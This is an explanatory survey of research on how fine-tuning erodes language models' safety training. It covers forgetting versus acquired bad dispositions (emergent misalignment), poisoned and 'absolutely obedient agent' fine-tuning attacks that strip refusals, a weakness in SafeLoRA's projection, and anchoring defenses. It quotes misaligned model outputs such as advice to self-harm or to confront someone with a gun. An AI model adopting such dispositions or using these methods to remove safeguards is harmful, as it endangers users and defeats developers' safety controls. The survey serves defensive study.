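# When fine-tuning safety defenses target the wrong cause: predicted failures and the evidence for them

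## How does fine-tuning undo a model's safety, and when does a defense target the wrong cause?

Fine-tuning is the further training of a finished language model on a smaller set of examples, usually to make it better at one job. For example, a company collects a few thousand requests with the replies it wants, then adjusts a general chat model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) until those replies become more probable. Training lowers the average of −log p(reply | request), where p is the probability that the model assigns to the reply, and this formula has no term for safety. Anyone can fine-tune a model whose weights are public, and several sellers of closed models offer fine-tuning as a service, in which the customer uploads data and gets access to a customized model.

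Full fine-tuning changes every weight. LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which needs fewer computing resources, keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small add-on called an adapter. For a weight matrix W with d rows and k columns, the adapter is two thin matrices, B (d by r) and A (r by k), and the model uses W plus a scaled copy of the product BA. The rank r is small, for example 32 in *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026), while d and k are typically in the thousands. Most of the experiments below use LoRA, and the choice between LoRA and full fine-tuning considerably affects how much safety the model retains.

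Before release, developers also put a model through safety training. They train it on examples of good replies, or on people's preferences between replies, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimization (DPO). *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) describes the aim as getting the model to refuse harmful requests. But when a customer later fine-tunes the model, this changes the same weights that safety training adjusted, so it can undo that training. Here, erosion means any loss of safe behaviour through fine-tuning, whatever its cause.

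### Mathematics problems and insecure code

In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) safety-trained LLaMA2-7B, an open model from Meta, on 10,000 examples. Half were harmful requests paired with refusals, and half were harmless requests that looked harmful. They then fine-tuned the model on 5,000 school mathematics problems from the GSM8K collection, which contained nothing harmful. Afterwards, the model gave harmful answers to 66.0% of harmful requests (the attack success rate), averaged over three test sets and judged by the safety classifier Llama-Guard-3-8B. Alssum and colleagues attributed the damage to forgetting, the loss of earlier-trained safe behaviour as a side effect of training on something else.

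How much safety a model loses in fine-tuning depends on the task. In the same set-up, training on Python code led to an attack success rate of 46.4%, while training on the sentiment of film reviews led to only 6.2%.

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety even when the training data is harmless. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of ordinary instructions and answers. They gave each model 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that Meta or OpenAI prohibits, and GPT-4 scored every reply for harm from 1 to 5. One pass over Alpaca raised the share of replies scored 5, the most harmful, from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2. Qi and colleagues suggested that the models might be forgetting their safety training,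 or that being helpful might inherently conflict with being harmless, but did not choose between these explanations.

Later work has confirmed the effect in newer models. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on only 100 Alpaca examples, and the attack success rate rose from 6.2% to 75.4%, with GPT-4o mini as judge. *RefusalGuard* (2026) found that LoRA fine-tuning on GSM8K substantially damaged safety in two model families, though less than harmful data did. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) extends the finding to models that take audio input.

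Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests whose answers contained security holes, and the model then gave malicious replies to questions that had nothing to do with programming. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2026) cites a reply to an everyday lifestyle question that advised self-harm. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) gives two completions of a piece of everyday advice by DeepSeek-V3.1. The model wrote "end the friendship" after fine-tuning on secure code, and "track them down and confront them with a gun" after fine-tuning on insecure code.

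Nobody had asked for anything harmful, so a missing refusal cannot fully explain the misbehaviour. The model seems to have an acquired disposition, a tendency to misbehave that comes from the fine-tuning data and extends beyond those data. The broad form, in which narrowly bad training data lead to misbehaviour on unrelated questions, is called emergent misalignment.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI and found that incorrect advice in eight other domains, from health to car maintenance, also produced it, while correct answers in the same domains did not. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, complicate the picture of a single bad character. Across six training domains, some of their harmful models described themselves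 as misaligned, while others that behaved just as harmfully described themselves as aligned.

The effect is also smaller than the anecdotes suggest. Kaczér and colleagues applied the standard test, in which a judge model (here GPT-4o mini) scores answers to open-ended questions from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 on alignment and above 50 on coherence. After training on insecure code, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba, gave misaligned answers 4.0% of the time, compared with 1.3% after training on secure code and 0.08% before any fine-tuning. Training on bad legal advice raised the rate to 25.3%.

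### Where poisoned data fit

Some real fine-tuning sets are poisoned, meaning that a stated share of the data consists of harmful requests with harmful answers, mixed into an ordinary task. Alssum and colleagues replaced 10% of the task data with such examples. Attack success rose from 66.0% to 76.7% for the mathematics model, a modest addition to the damage the task had already done. For the film-review model, it rose from 6.2% to 78.3%. The task alone had removed few of that model's refusals, so almost all of the harm came from the poison.

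Poisoned data can make a model forget its safety training, but they also contradict that training directly by pairing requests the model used to refuse with answers that comply. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on only ten such pairs, for under 20 cents, and the share of replies given the worst score for harmfulness rose from 1.8% to 88.8%.

Yet a model can comply with harmful requests without being malicious. The insecure-code examples pair a harmless request with an answer that secretly harms the person asking, and a model can plausibly generalize from that to being an assistant that harms people. A poisoned example pairs a harmful request with the answer the user wanted, so it may teach the model only to obey.

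A "helpful-only" version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI trained never to refuse a request, offers some support for this. Wang and colleagues gave it the questions that expose emergent misalignment. It scored 7% because it behaved badly in a few narrow areas, such as suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user, but it showed no general misalignment. After they fine-tuned it on incorrect advice, it became broadly misaligned to about the same degree as the ordinary safety-trained model. A lack of refusals therefore need not make a model broadly misaligned, and fine-tuning can cause broad misalignment in a model that had few refusals to lose. This is evidence by analogy, though, because the helpful-only model was not produced by poisoned fine-tuning. One still has to measure whether a given poisoned dataset also creates broad misalignment.

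In another attack from the 2023 work, Qi and colleagues wrote ten conversations in which the model calls itself an "absolutely obedient agent" and carries out harmless instructions. After ten passes over this set, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave replies that received the worst score to 87.3% of harmful requests. This attack is even harder to classify because the training data contain no toxic content, the model learned a new self-description from them, and the damage appears as lost refusals.

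### Two families of defense, four predictions

Some defenses aim to preserve properties the model had before fine-tuning. An anchoring defense keeps the fine-tuned model close to the original in its weights, internal activations or outputs. For example, a KL penalty adds a term to the training loss that grows as the model's output probabilities move away from the original model's. In replay, another defense of this kind, the trainer mixes stored safety examples, or the original model's outputs on them, into the fine-tuning set.

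The other family of defenses targets a specific bad trait, or the data that teach it. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, 2026) studies one such disposition-targeting defense. It begins with a persona vector, a direction in the model's internal activations associated with a character trait. To get a vector for "evil", as Kaczér and colleagues describe, researchers have the model answer the same questions when instructed to be evil and when instructed to be helpful, and take the average difference between its activations. In preventative steering, the trainer adds this vector to the activations during fine-tuning and removes it before anyone uses the model. Because the vector already supplies the trait, the training data put little pressure on the weights to encode it. Inoculation prompting is similar but uses written instructions instead of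 a vector. The model's standing instructions tell it to be evil and malicious during training, and they are removed before use.

If each family works against its own kind of erosion and no other, the predictions are simple.

| | Forgetting (for example, after mathematics problems) | Acquired disposition (for example, after insecure code) |
|---|---|---|
| **Anchoring or replay** | Works: the model stays near the state in which it refused, or keeps practising refusals. | Fails: the defense preserves old behaviour but does nothing specific about the trait in the new data. |
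| **Disposition-targeting** | Fails: the data contain no bad trait to counter, and refusals fade anyway. | Works: the defense removes the pressure to learn the trait. |

The two cells marked "fails" are crossover cases, in which a defense built for one kind of erosion is used against the other. Poisoned fine-tuning has no column of its own because it combines ordinary forgetting with direct training to comply. Under the simple scheme, anchoring would help with the forgetting but leave the trained compliance in place.

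All of this assumes that a defense works only against the cause its designers had in mind. That assumption is convenient but may well be false, so it needs testing as much as the predictions do.

These predictions are open to doubt even before any trial. Kaczér and colleagues point out that a KL penalty resists any kind of change from the original model. Becoming malicious is such a change, so a strong enough penalty ought to resist it too, along with much useful learning. The prediction that anchoring fails against an acquired disposition therefore needs an extra assumption, such as that the disposition takes only a small change or appears on questions where the penalty never applied. The opposite prediction, that a vector countering a push toward evil won't help when a model is trained on mathematics problems, looks safer in theory because those problems don't create that push. Even this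 prediction could fail if the vector overlaps with whatever governs refusals.

The early replay results do not fully fit the scheme either. Qi and colleagues mixed refusals into GPT-3.5 Turbo's fine-tuning data. Against 100 harmful examples, 100 refusals cut the share of worst-score replies from 91.8% to 23.0%. With Alpaca, where forgetting seems the likely cause, 500 refusals cut it only from 31.8% to 19.7%, and 1,000 did no better. The defense did not work best where the table predicts it should, but this is weak evidence because refusals made up very different shares of the training data in the two cases.

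Some datasets also don't fit neatly into one of the two categories. Tang and colleagues fine-tuned models on data that teach sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user) and on data that teach hallucination (making things up). Without any steering, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had an attack success rate of 8% after the sycophancy data and 61% after the hallucination data, measured on the HarmBench set of harmful requests with HarmBench's own classifier as judge. Two Qwen models showed the same gap. The hallucination data had apparently weakened refusals as well, so a defense that does well on such data could be working against either kind of erosion.

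### Lost refusals and lost ability

Harmless training can also make a model worse at everything, and people often use the word "drift" for both this and the loss of refusals. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, for example, uses "capability drift" for the weakening of alignment that any narrow fine-tuning can cause. The two losses need separate names because one can happen without the other. Guo and colleagues measured both in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after Alpaca training. They measured ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores about 25%.

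| Fine-tuning on Alpaca | Attack success rate | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2% | 68.6% |
| Full, 100 examples | 75.4% | 55.0% |
| Full, 5,000 examples | 71.2% | 28.0% |
| LoRA, 100 examples | 2.4% | 68.2% |
| LoRA, 5,000 examples | 44.8% | 65.3% |

LoRA with 5,000 examples comes closest to removing refusals without reducing ability. The model answers nearly half of the harmful requests and scores about three points lower on general knowledge. Full fine-tuning on the same data leaves a model that scores not far above chance. Guo and colleagues call the loss of ability after 100 examples mild. That description fits Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which lost under five points while its attack success rate rose to 63.6%, but it understates the loss for a Llama model that dropped almost fourteen points.

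A general decline in a model's abilities can distort its safety score in either direction. A damaged model may look safe because it fails to produce a usable harmful answer. Qi and colleagues suspected this was why longer training on Alpaca did not make their models more harmful. A judge may also rate a damaged model's garbled replies as misaligned. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) therefore reserves the term emergent misalignment for a genuine change of behaviour outside the training domain, and measures capability, coherence and refusal alongside it.

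An attack success rate means little without the names of the test and the judge. When Tang and colleagues steered Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct against sycophancy during fine-tuning, the results differed across three benchmarks. HarmBench showed no net change, at 48%. StrongREJECT, scored by GPT-4o mini, improved from 67% to 61% (lower is safer), while compliance with the unsafe prompts in XSTest, judged by GPT-4, worsened from 42% to 59%. Attack success rates also don't measure over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, so a model that declined every request would score a perfect 0%.

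## How can lost safety training be told apart from a learned bad disposition?

Either lost safety training or a learned bad disposition could produce a high misalignment score. Kaczér and colleagues list the forgetting of alignment training as one partial explanation of emergent misalignment, so researchers can't assume that broad misbehaviour is learned. The two explanations predict different results, and researchers have tested several of these predictions.

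| Test | If the model forgot its safety training | If the model acquired a disposition |
|---|---|---|
| Give bad data to a model that never learned to refuse | Little changes, because there is little to lose | Broad misbehaviour appears anyway |
| Replace the bad answers with good ones on the same topic | Similar damage | Most of the damage disappears |
| Send the model harmful requests | It complies more often | It may still refuse |
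| Compare it with the pre-trained model, question by question | The answers are alike | The answers depend on the fine-tuning data |
| Look at its internal activations | Activity linked to safety fades | Activity linked to bad characters grows |

### Models with few refusals to lose

Wang and colleagues ran the most direct test. They trained a helpful-only version of GPT-4o on incorrect advice, and it became about as misaligned as the ordinary model did. OpenAI had filtered refusals out of the helpful-only model's training data, so forgetting refusals can't be the whole explanation. But the model could still have learned to be a decent assistant in other ways, and the experiment doesn't rule out that fine-tuning made it forget those.

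Wang and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, in which a model writes its own answers and a grader scores them. They rewarded o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, for insecure code or for inaccurate advice on health, law or car maintenance. Misalignment grew as training went on, even though the model had no bad answers to copy. This time the helpful-only version became substantially more misaligned than the safety-trained one, so safety training apparently gave some protection. Wang and colleagues suspect that a model's starting behaviour matters more when the model learns from its own answers. The comparison is imperfect because the helpful-only o3-mini still refused requests in some areas.

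In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) seem to have found the reverse case, a model that became broadly misaligned but still refused harmful requests. They trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, which made it misaligned on open-ended questions, but they saw no strong signal on the StrongREJECT set of harmful requests. They concluded that emergent misalignment mainly affects harmless questions and leaves the answers to harmful ones largely unchanged. They give no figures for this, and it can't hold for all bad data, since the hallucination data that Tang and colleagues used apparently weakened refusals too. Still, it seems that a model can lose its refusals without becoming broadly misaligned, and can become broadly misaligned without losing its refusals.

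### Good and bad answers on the same topic

If forgetting safety training caused the misalignment, it shouldn't matter much whether the new answers are good or bad. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four open models on medical, legal and security questions, once with subtly harmful answers and once with good ones. GPT-4o mini judged 17% to 35% of replies to be misaligned when the models were trained on harmful answers, and at most 0.42% (one reply in 240) when they were trained on good ones. The topics and training recipe were the same, so most of the difference must come from the content of the answers.

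In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of them fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest harmless dishes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. The researchers then rewrote the questions with a maritime setting. The model gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to a user who was bored on a fishing trip, but never to a user who was bored on a road trip. If training on recipes had simply weakened the model's safety, there would be no obvious reason for the misaligned answers to appear in the fishing version and not the road trip version.

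Harmless training data sometimes causes misalignment too, though less than harmful data does. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that models trained on chemistry questions from StackOverflow became broadly misaligned whether they learned from the most upvoted or the most downvoted human answers, although the downvoted answers caused more misalignment. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (Costa and Vicente, 2026) tested Qwen3-235B, a large open model, with GPT-4o as judge. The model's average alignment score fell from 93 to 82 after training on secure code and to 61 after training on insecure code. About a third of the drop from insecure code therefore also occurred with secure code, and that part may well be forgetting. The scores of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did not fall after training on secure code.

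In one experiment in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026), the supposedly harmless control produced more misalignment than the insecure code. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time after training on insecure code, and 4.5% to 8.0% of the time after training on the same kind of code presented as teaching material. When a model shows this little misalignment, the standard comparison may not be able to separate lost safety training from a learned bad disposition.

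### How much does a quick recovery prove?

Emergent misalignment is easy to undo, at least on the usual tests. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code, then on about 120 examples of secure code, which lowered its misalignment score to 0.1%. Correct health advice worked almost as well, lowering the score to 0.5%. Neither set of examples taught the model to refuse, so the recovery suggests, but doesn't prove, that its earlier good behaviour had survived the insecure-code training. Some other kinds of misbehaviour had not quite returned to their original level after 180 training steps, and Wang and colleagues don't claim that light fine-tuning can fix every kind of misalignment.

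Even taken at face value, a quick recovery doesn't show whether a model lost its safety training or learned a bad disposition. Guo and colleagues argue that harmless fine-tuning disrupts a routing mechanism, the part of the model's processing that leads from a harmful request to a refusal. They say this explains both why safety breaks so easily and why developers can restore it. If they are right, forgotten refusals should also come back quickly.

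Rao and colleagues raise a more basic doubt. When they first trained their misaligned model on safe financial advice, it recovered within 40 examples and then resisted a second round of bad advice. But the safe answers were considerably longer than the risky ones, and once the lengths were matched, the recovered model could be made misaligned again. In their abstract, they also claim that the rapid recovery itself largely disappeared, but the results they describe mainly support the narrower claim that recovery was not permanent. They also found that sudden turns in the LoRA adapter's weights, which earlier work had linked to the onset of misalignment, did not correspond to the model's behaviour. These results come from one model and mostly from one dataset, but they are a good reason to match answer lengths before drawing conclusions from comparing good and bad data.

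Standard questions can also fail to reveal that recovery is incomplete. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless and honest conversation. The resulting models could look aligned on the standard questions and still misbehave when prompted to answer as a Python string, a format that resembles the insecure-code data. Models that appear to recover after 120 examples may have the same problem.

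### Does the model fall back on its pre-training?

Before any safety training, a language model is pre-trained to predict text. If bad fine-tuning only erased the later safety training, the result should behave much like the pre-trained model. To test this, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models, each with 32 billion weights, on several narrow datasets. They drew 50 or 100 answers to every question from both the fine-tuned and the pre-trained versions, had an OpenAI model rate each answer from 0 (harmful) to 100 (harmless), and averaged the scores for each question.

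They then ran two statistical tests on the paired averages. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test checks whether the differences between the two models tend to lie on one side of zero. The Pearson correlation, r, measures how much the questions that draw harmful answers from one model also draw them from the other, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. In the table, a result counts as significant if p was below 0.01.

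| Questions | Fine-tuned models | Significantly different | Significantly correlated | Average r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard misalignment questions (24) | 16 | 5 | 0 | 0.28 |
| Harmful-behaviour questions (320) | 7 | 7 | 6 | 0.30 |
| Ordinary user questions (1,414) | 5 | 3 | 3 | 0.30 |

On the larger question sets, most of the fine-tuned models differed from the pre-trained one, which counts against simple erasure. They did resemble it slightly, since a correlation of 0.30 means that the pre-trained model's scores account for about 9% of the variation between questions. Zhang and colleagues also compared the spread of scores on each question and found weaker correlations, averaging 0.18 to 0.22. The smallest set, with only 24 questions, was too small to reliably detect correlations of this size.

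Even the modest resemblance is hard to interpret. Some questions may lead almost any model to give harmful answers, and Zhang and colleagues did not compare their fine-tuned models with a pre-trained model from another family to check this. A pre-trained model also isn't trained to follow instructions, so they had to rewrite the prompts in a question-and-answer format, which could make it look more different from the fine-tuned models than it is. One of their arguments avoids these problems. If the pre-trained model determined the outcome, fine-tuning the same model on different bad datasets should produce nearly the same scores on every question, but it doesn't.

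*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) compared four models with different pre-training. One, whose pre-training favoured text about aligned AI, was less misaligned than the others to begin with. If bad fine-tuning exposed the underlying pre-trained model, better pre-training should have reduced the misalignment that followed. But all four models became misaligned after fine-tuning on each of three bad datasets, and no kind of pre-training consistently did better than the rest.

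### Evidence from inside the model

Behaviour can only partly separate the two causes, so several groups have looked at activations. Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations into many features, few of which are active at once. They found a "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o that responds most strongly to quotations from morally dubious characters. It became more active in every emergently misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in the misaligned models suppressed them. They suggest that a model learns many characters in pre-training, and that fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens the characters that make those answers more probable, so the model takes on their other traits too.

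Vetter and colleagues compared each of their misaligned models with a version of the same model trained on good answers. The misaligned models had stronger features for sarcasm, manipulation and jailbreak personas (characters that users ask a model to play so that it drops its restrictions), and weaker features for refusal, empathy, responding to a crisis and being an assistant. A single fine-tuning run can therefore strengthen bad characters and weaken safety at the same time.

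Whether the weakening counts as forgetting is less clear. Both twins were fine-tuned on the same topic, so comparing them cancels out any loss that all such training causes. The remaining loss is specific to training on the bad answers, and it may just be part of a shift toward a worse character.

Vetter and colleagues then changed individual features by hand. When they strengthened a jailbreak-persona feature in a well-behaved model, Google's Gemma 3 27B, it gave misaligned answers 62% of the time, more than any of their bad datasets had produced. In the misaligned models, they could often restore good behaviour by weakening a bad feature or strengthening a safe one. For example, strengthening a feature for the assistant role cut Llama's misalignment rate after training on bad medical advice from 22.9% to 1.7%. Because either remedy can work, the experiment doesn't show whether the harm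 came from a stronger bad feature or a weaker safe one. They also chose the features partly by reading descriptions of them, and most of the features that shifted had no obvious connection to alignment.

If fine-tuning only strengthens a character the model already has, that character should be present before fine-tuning. Nadaf looked for it in the original Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct by running the model on the same answers twice, once with instructions describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once with instructions describing the speaker as careful. The difference in activations gave a small set of directions, called a persona subspace. The subspaces for four unrelated subjects overlapped far more than expected by chance. Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on bad data while removing this subspace from its activations at every step. The rate of misaligned answers, as judged by Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct,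 fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random subspace of the same size left it at 27.5%. Adding the persona subspace to the original model, without fine-tuning, raised the rate from zero to as much as 45.4%.

That last result is difficult to explain as forgetting, because the original model hadn't lost anything. The removal experiment is weaker evidence than it looks. The removal also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad advice in its training data, so Nadaf may have taken away the model's ability to represent any kind of bad speaker. The subspace also came from a model that had already been instruction-tuned, so it is unclear whether the structure dates from pre-training.

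Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, doubt that emergent misalignment is a change of character. Using the model's activations before fine-tuning, they measured how far each test prompt lay from the centre of the fine-tuning data. After fine-tuning, the model gave more evil answers to prompts closer to the centre, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and evilness across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Models that had only been instructed to be evil showed no such pattern. Presenting the same content as code instead of advice cut misalignment by 52.5% on average. Li and colleagues also extracted a "misalignment direction" from a model trained on insecure code and removed it from one trained on bad medical advice, which made the second model worse. This is hard to reconcile with Nadaf's shared subspace, which also covers code,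 although Nadaf derived it from prompted characters and Li and colleagues worked with fine-tuned models. The results of Li and colleagues are evidence against a single evil character common to all misaligned models. They give little support to the idea that models forget their safety training, since the misbehaviour still depends on the content and form of the fine-tuning data.

Costa and Vicente propose another kind of damage, persona-model collapse, that doesn't fit neatly into either category. In it, the model becomes less able to keep different characters distinct and consistent. They had four large models play 100 characters, each answering a 30-item questionnaire about morality ten times. GPT-4o chose the ends of the rating scale for 19% of its answers before fine-tuning, 48% after fine-tuning on secure code and 73% after fine-tuning on insecure code. Consistency across repeated answers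 fell by an average of 75% after insecure code, but it also fell by 60% after secure code, so most of that loss seems to come from fine-tuning in general. None of the four models showed a detectable drop on a general-knowledge test after insecure code, so a broad loss of ability is an unlikely explanation.

### Harmless data can still teach a model to comply

These tests are needed even when the fine-tuning data contain nothing harmful, because forgetting may not be the cause of a loss of safety. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *Safety Offset Learning* that benign examples can teach a model to stop refusing, and that this can carry over to harmful requests. Such a model has learned a general tendency from its data, as it would from bad advice, even though a reviewer could read every example and find nothing wrong.

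There are also hints of broader misbehaviour after harmless training. In OpenAI's toxic-persona study, GPT-4o became mildly misaligned within 5 to 10 steps of fine-tuning on harmless text written by people. It also became slightly incoherent, so the misalignment could be a result of general damage to the model.

Forgetting remains the more natural explanation for safety loss after fine-tuning on the mathematics problems that Alssum and colleagues used, because the problems have nothing to do with what a model should refuse. It is a less certain explanation when the training data is a general instruction set such as Alpaca, in which thousands of examples show the model doing whatever a user asks.

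## What do anchoring defenses constrain, and where should they fail?

Anchoring defenses differ in what they constrain and on which inputs. Most come from continual learning, the study of how to train one network on several tasks in sequence without it forgetting the earlier ones. Researchers first tried many of these defenses on image classifiers and video games. Alssum and colleagues adapted several to language models by treating safety training as the first task and the customer's fine-tuning as the second.

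In the formulas below, θ stands for the weights during fine-tuning, θ₀ for the weights of the original safe model, and L_user for the ordinary training loss on the customer's data. The trainer chooses the constants λ, α and β, which set the strength of each constraint. The table describes the versions that researchers use for safety.

| Method | What it constrains | On which inputs | Safety data needed? |
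|---|---|---|---|
| Elastic weight consolidation | Weights that matter for safety | None directly | Yes, before fine-tuning, to find those weights |
| SafeLoRA | The direction of the weight update | None; it acts after training | No, but it needs a safety-trained and an untrained version of the model |
| Learning without forgetting | Activations in the last layer | The user's data | No |
| LDIFS | Activations in several layers | The user's data | No |
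| KL penalty | Output probabilities | The user's data | No |
| A-GEM | The direction of each training step | Stored safety examples | Yes |
| Dark experience replay | Outputs before conversion to probabilities | Stored safety examples | Yes |

### Constraints on the weights

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) ties each weight to its old value. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, compared it to a set of springs, with the stiffest springs on the weights that matter most for the old task. For safety, the loss becomes

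L = L_user + Σᵢ (λ/2) · Fᵢ · (θᵢ − θ₀ᵢ)²

where the sum runs over all weights. Fᵢ is the Fisher information of weight i. Near a minimum it equals the curvature of the old task's loss, meaning how sharply that loss rises when the weight moves. The formula comes from Bayes' rule. The old data make some settings of the weights more probable than others, and Kirkpatrick and colleagues approximate that distribution with a bell curve centred on the learned weights, which is narrow where F is large.

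Suppose a single weight starts at 0 and the user's task, with loss ½(θ − 1)², would move it to 1. With the penalty added, it settles at 1/(1 + λF). If λF is 9, the weight moves only a tenth of the way, and if F is 0, it moves the whole way. When Kirkpatrick and colleagues used the same stiffness for every weight in a network trained on images of handwritten digits, the network forgot less but could not learn the new task properly.

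EWC protects the right weights only if its estimate of F is good. If the trainer computes F from refusals, a weight that matters only for honest medical advice is held weakly. The estimate also describes the loss near the starting point, so it can become misleading as the weights move away. Buzzega, Boschini and colleagues (2020) suggest in *Dark Experience for General Continual Learning* that this is why EWC-style penalties did far worse than their replay method on image tasks. EWC's safety results were mixed. When Alssum and colleagues added it to their mathematics training, it only reduced the attack success rate from 66.0% to 44.8%. With code, the rate fell from 46.4% to 8.7%, but the model's score on a programming test also fell from 20.7% to 8.5%.

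SafeLoRA lets the trainer fine-tune an adapter as usual and then edits it. *Safe LoRA* (2024) starts from two versions of the same model, by default the chat model that developers release and the pre-trained model from which they made it. For each layer, V is the difference between their weights. From V comes a projection matrix

P = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ

and the method replaces the adapter's update ΔW with PΔW, the nearest update that the columns of V can express. The trainer need not change every layer. As *SafeMERGE* (2025) explains, a threshold on cosine similarity, which is 1 when two updates point the same way, controls the editing. *Safe Pruning LoRA* (2025) gives the reasoning behind such comparisons: if an update and its projection are very similar, fine-tuning has probably left the safety training intact.

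The algebra gives some reason to doubt that. V contains everything that changed between the two models, including how to follow instructions, so it isn't a pure safety direction. A projection also ignores sign. Since PV = V, we also have P(−V) = −V. An update that exactly reversed the safety training would therefore pass through unchanged, with a similarity of 1. Real fine-tuning is unlikely to produce an exact reversal, but an update can lie close to this "safety" subspace and still be harmful.

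### Constraints on the user's own data

The next three methods compare the fine-tuned model with the original on the fine-tuning examples. They need no safety data, so a company can use them when fine-tuning an open model without access to the developer's safety training set.

Li and Hoiem (2016), in *Learning without Forgetting*, worked with image classifiers. Before training, they recorded the probabilities that the old network gave to its old labels for each new image. They then trained the network to predict the new labels while keeping the old probabilities close to the recorded ones. To give small probabilities more weight, they took the square root of each and rescaled the results to add up to 1, which turns a split of 99% and 1% into about 91% and 9%. The version that Alssum and colleagues use for language models matches activations instead:

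L = L_user + β · average of ‖h_θ(x) − h_θ₀(x)‖² over the user's prompts x

Here h is the last hidden state, the list of numbers from which the model computes its output probabilities.

LDIFS (ℓ₂ distance in feature space) extends the comparison to several layers. Mukhoti, Gal and colleagues designed it for image models in *Fine-tuning can cripple your foundation model; preserving features may be the solution* (2023). They argued that the distance between two networks' weights is a poor measure of how similarly they behave, because networks with very different weights can produce nearly the same outputs. In the language-model version that Kaczér and colleagues tested, the penalty is the squared distance between the original and fine-tuned models' activations at every fifth layer and every token (a word or piece of a word).

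The KL penalty leaves the activations free and compares output probabilities:

L = L_user + λ · KL(p_θ ‖ p_θ₀)

Kaczér and colleagues compute it on the same examples they use for the task. With LoRA, they can get the original model's probabilities by running the model with the adapter switched off, so they don't need a second copy of the model in memory.

None of these penalties directly limits the model's behaviour outside the user's data. In principle, a model could keep the same activations on every mathematics problem, incur no penalty, and still answer every harmful request. Li and Hoiem acknowledged a version of this weakness, since the new images may poorly represent the old task, but found that the method worked anyway.

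Mukhoti and colleagues have stronger evidence that the protection extends beyond the data used for the penalty. They fine-tuned CLIP, a model that links images with text, on satellite photographs, then measured how accurately a simple classifier could use its features on eight other image collections, such as handwritten digits and traffic signs. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered average accuracy on those collections by 3.75 points. LDIFS raised it by 1.32 points, even though its penalty used only satellite photographs. Accuracy on the satellite photographs was nearly the same with LDIFS (98.2%) as with ordinary fine-tuning (98.9%).

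Image features may be an easy case, because photographs of different things share edges and textures. A mathematics problem may involve very little of whatever produces a refusal. Yet when Alssum and colleagues used learning without forgetting in their mathematics training, the attack success rate was only 2.7%. Some of that protection may come from the model learning less, since its mathematics accuracy was 20.4% instead of 24.8%. The protection spread less in Buzzega and colleagues' image tests, where learning without forgetting did worse on average than the EWC-style penalties. So a missing guarantee doesn't always lead to a failure, and researchers have to test each case.

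When the user's data contains bad advice or insecure code, the model learns the harmful behavior from the same data on which these penalties apply. A penalty on outputs therefore directly opposes learning that behavior, but it also opposes learning anything useful from the data.

### Constraints on stored safety examples

A trainer who has safety data can apply the constraint to the harmful requests themselves. Chaudhry, Ranzato and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Lifelong Learning with A-GEM*, keep a memory of old examples and use it to correct each training step. Let g be the gradient of the loss on the user's data, and g_ref the gradient on a random batch from the memory. If their dot product is negative, a step that helps the user's task would raise the loss on the stored examples, and the method removes the conflicting part:

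g̃ = g − (g·g_ref / g_ref·g_ref) · g_ref

If the dot product is zero or positive, the step doesn't change. With only two weights, g = (3, −1) and g_ref = (0, 1) give g̃ = (3, 0). The second weight no longer moves, while the first moves as much as before. If the step is small enough, the average loss on the sampled batch stays the same. The loss on one stored request can still rise if the loss on another falls.

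A-GEM therefore intervenes only when the gradient from the user's data conflicts with the gradient from the stored refusals. Bad advice on car maintenance may cause little conflict because its gradient could be nearly perpendicular to the refusal gradient. A-GEM would then leave almost all of it unchanged.

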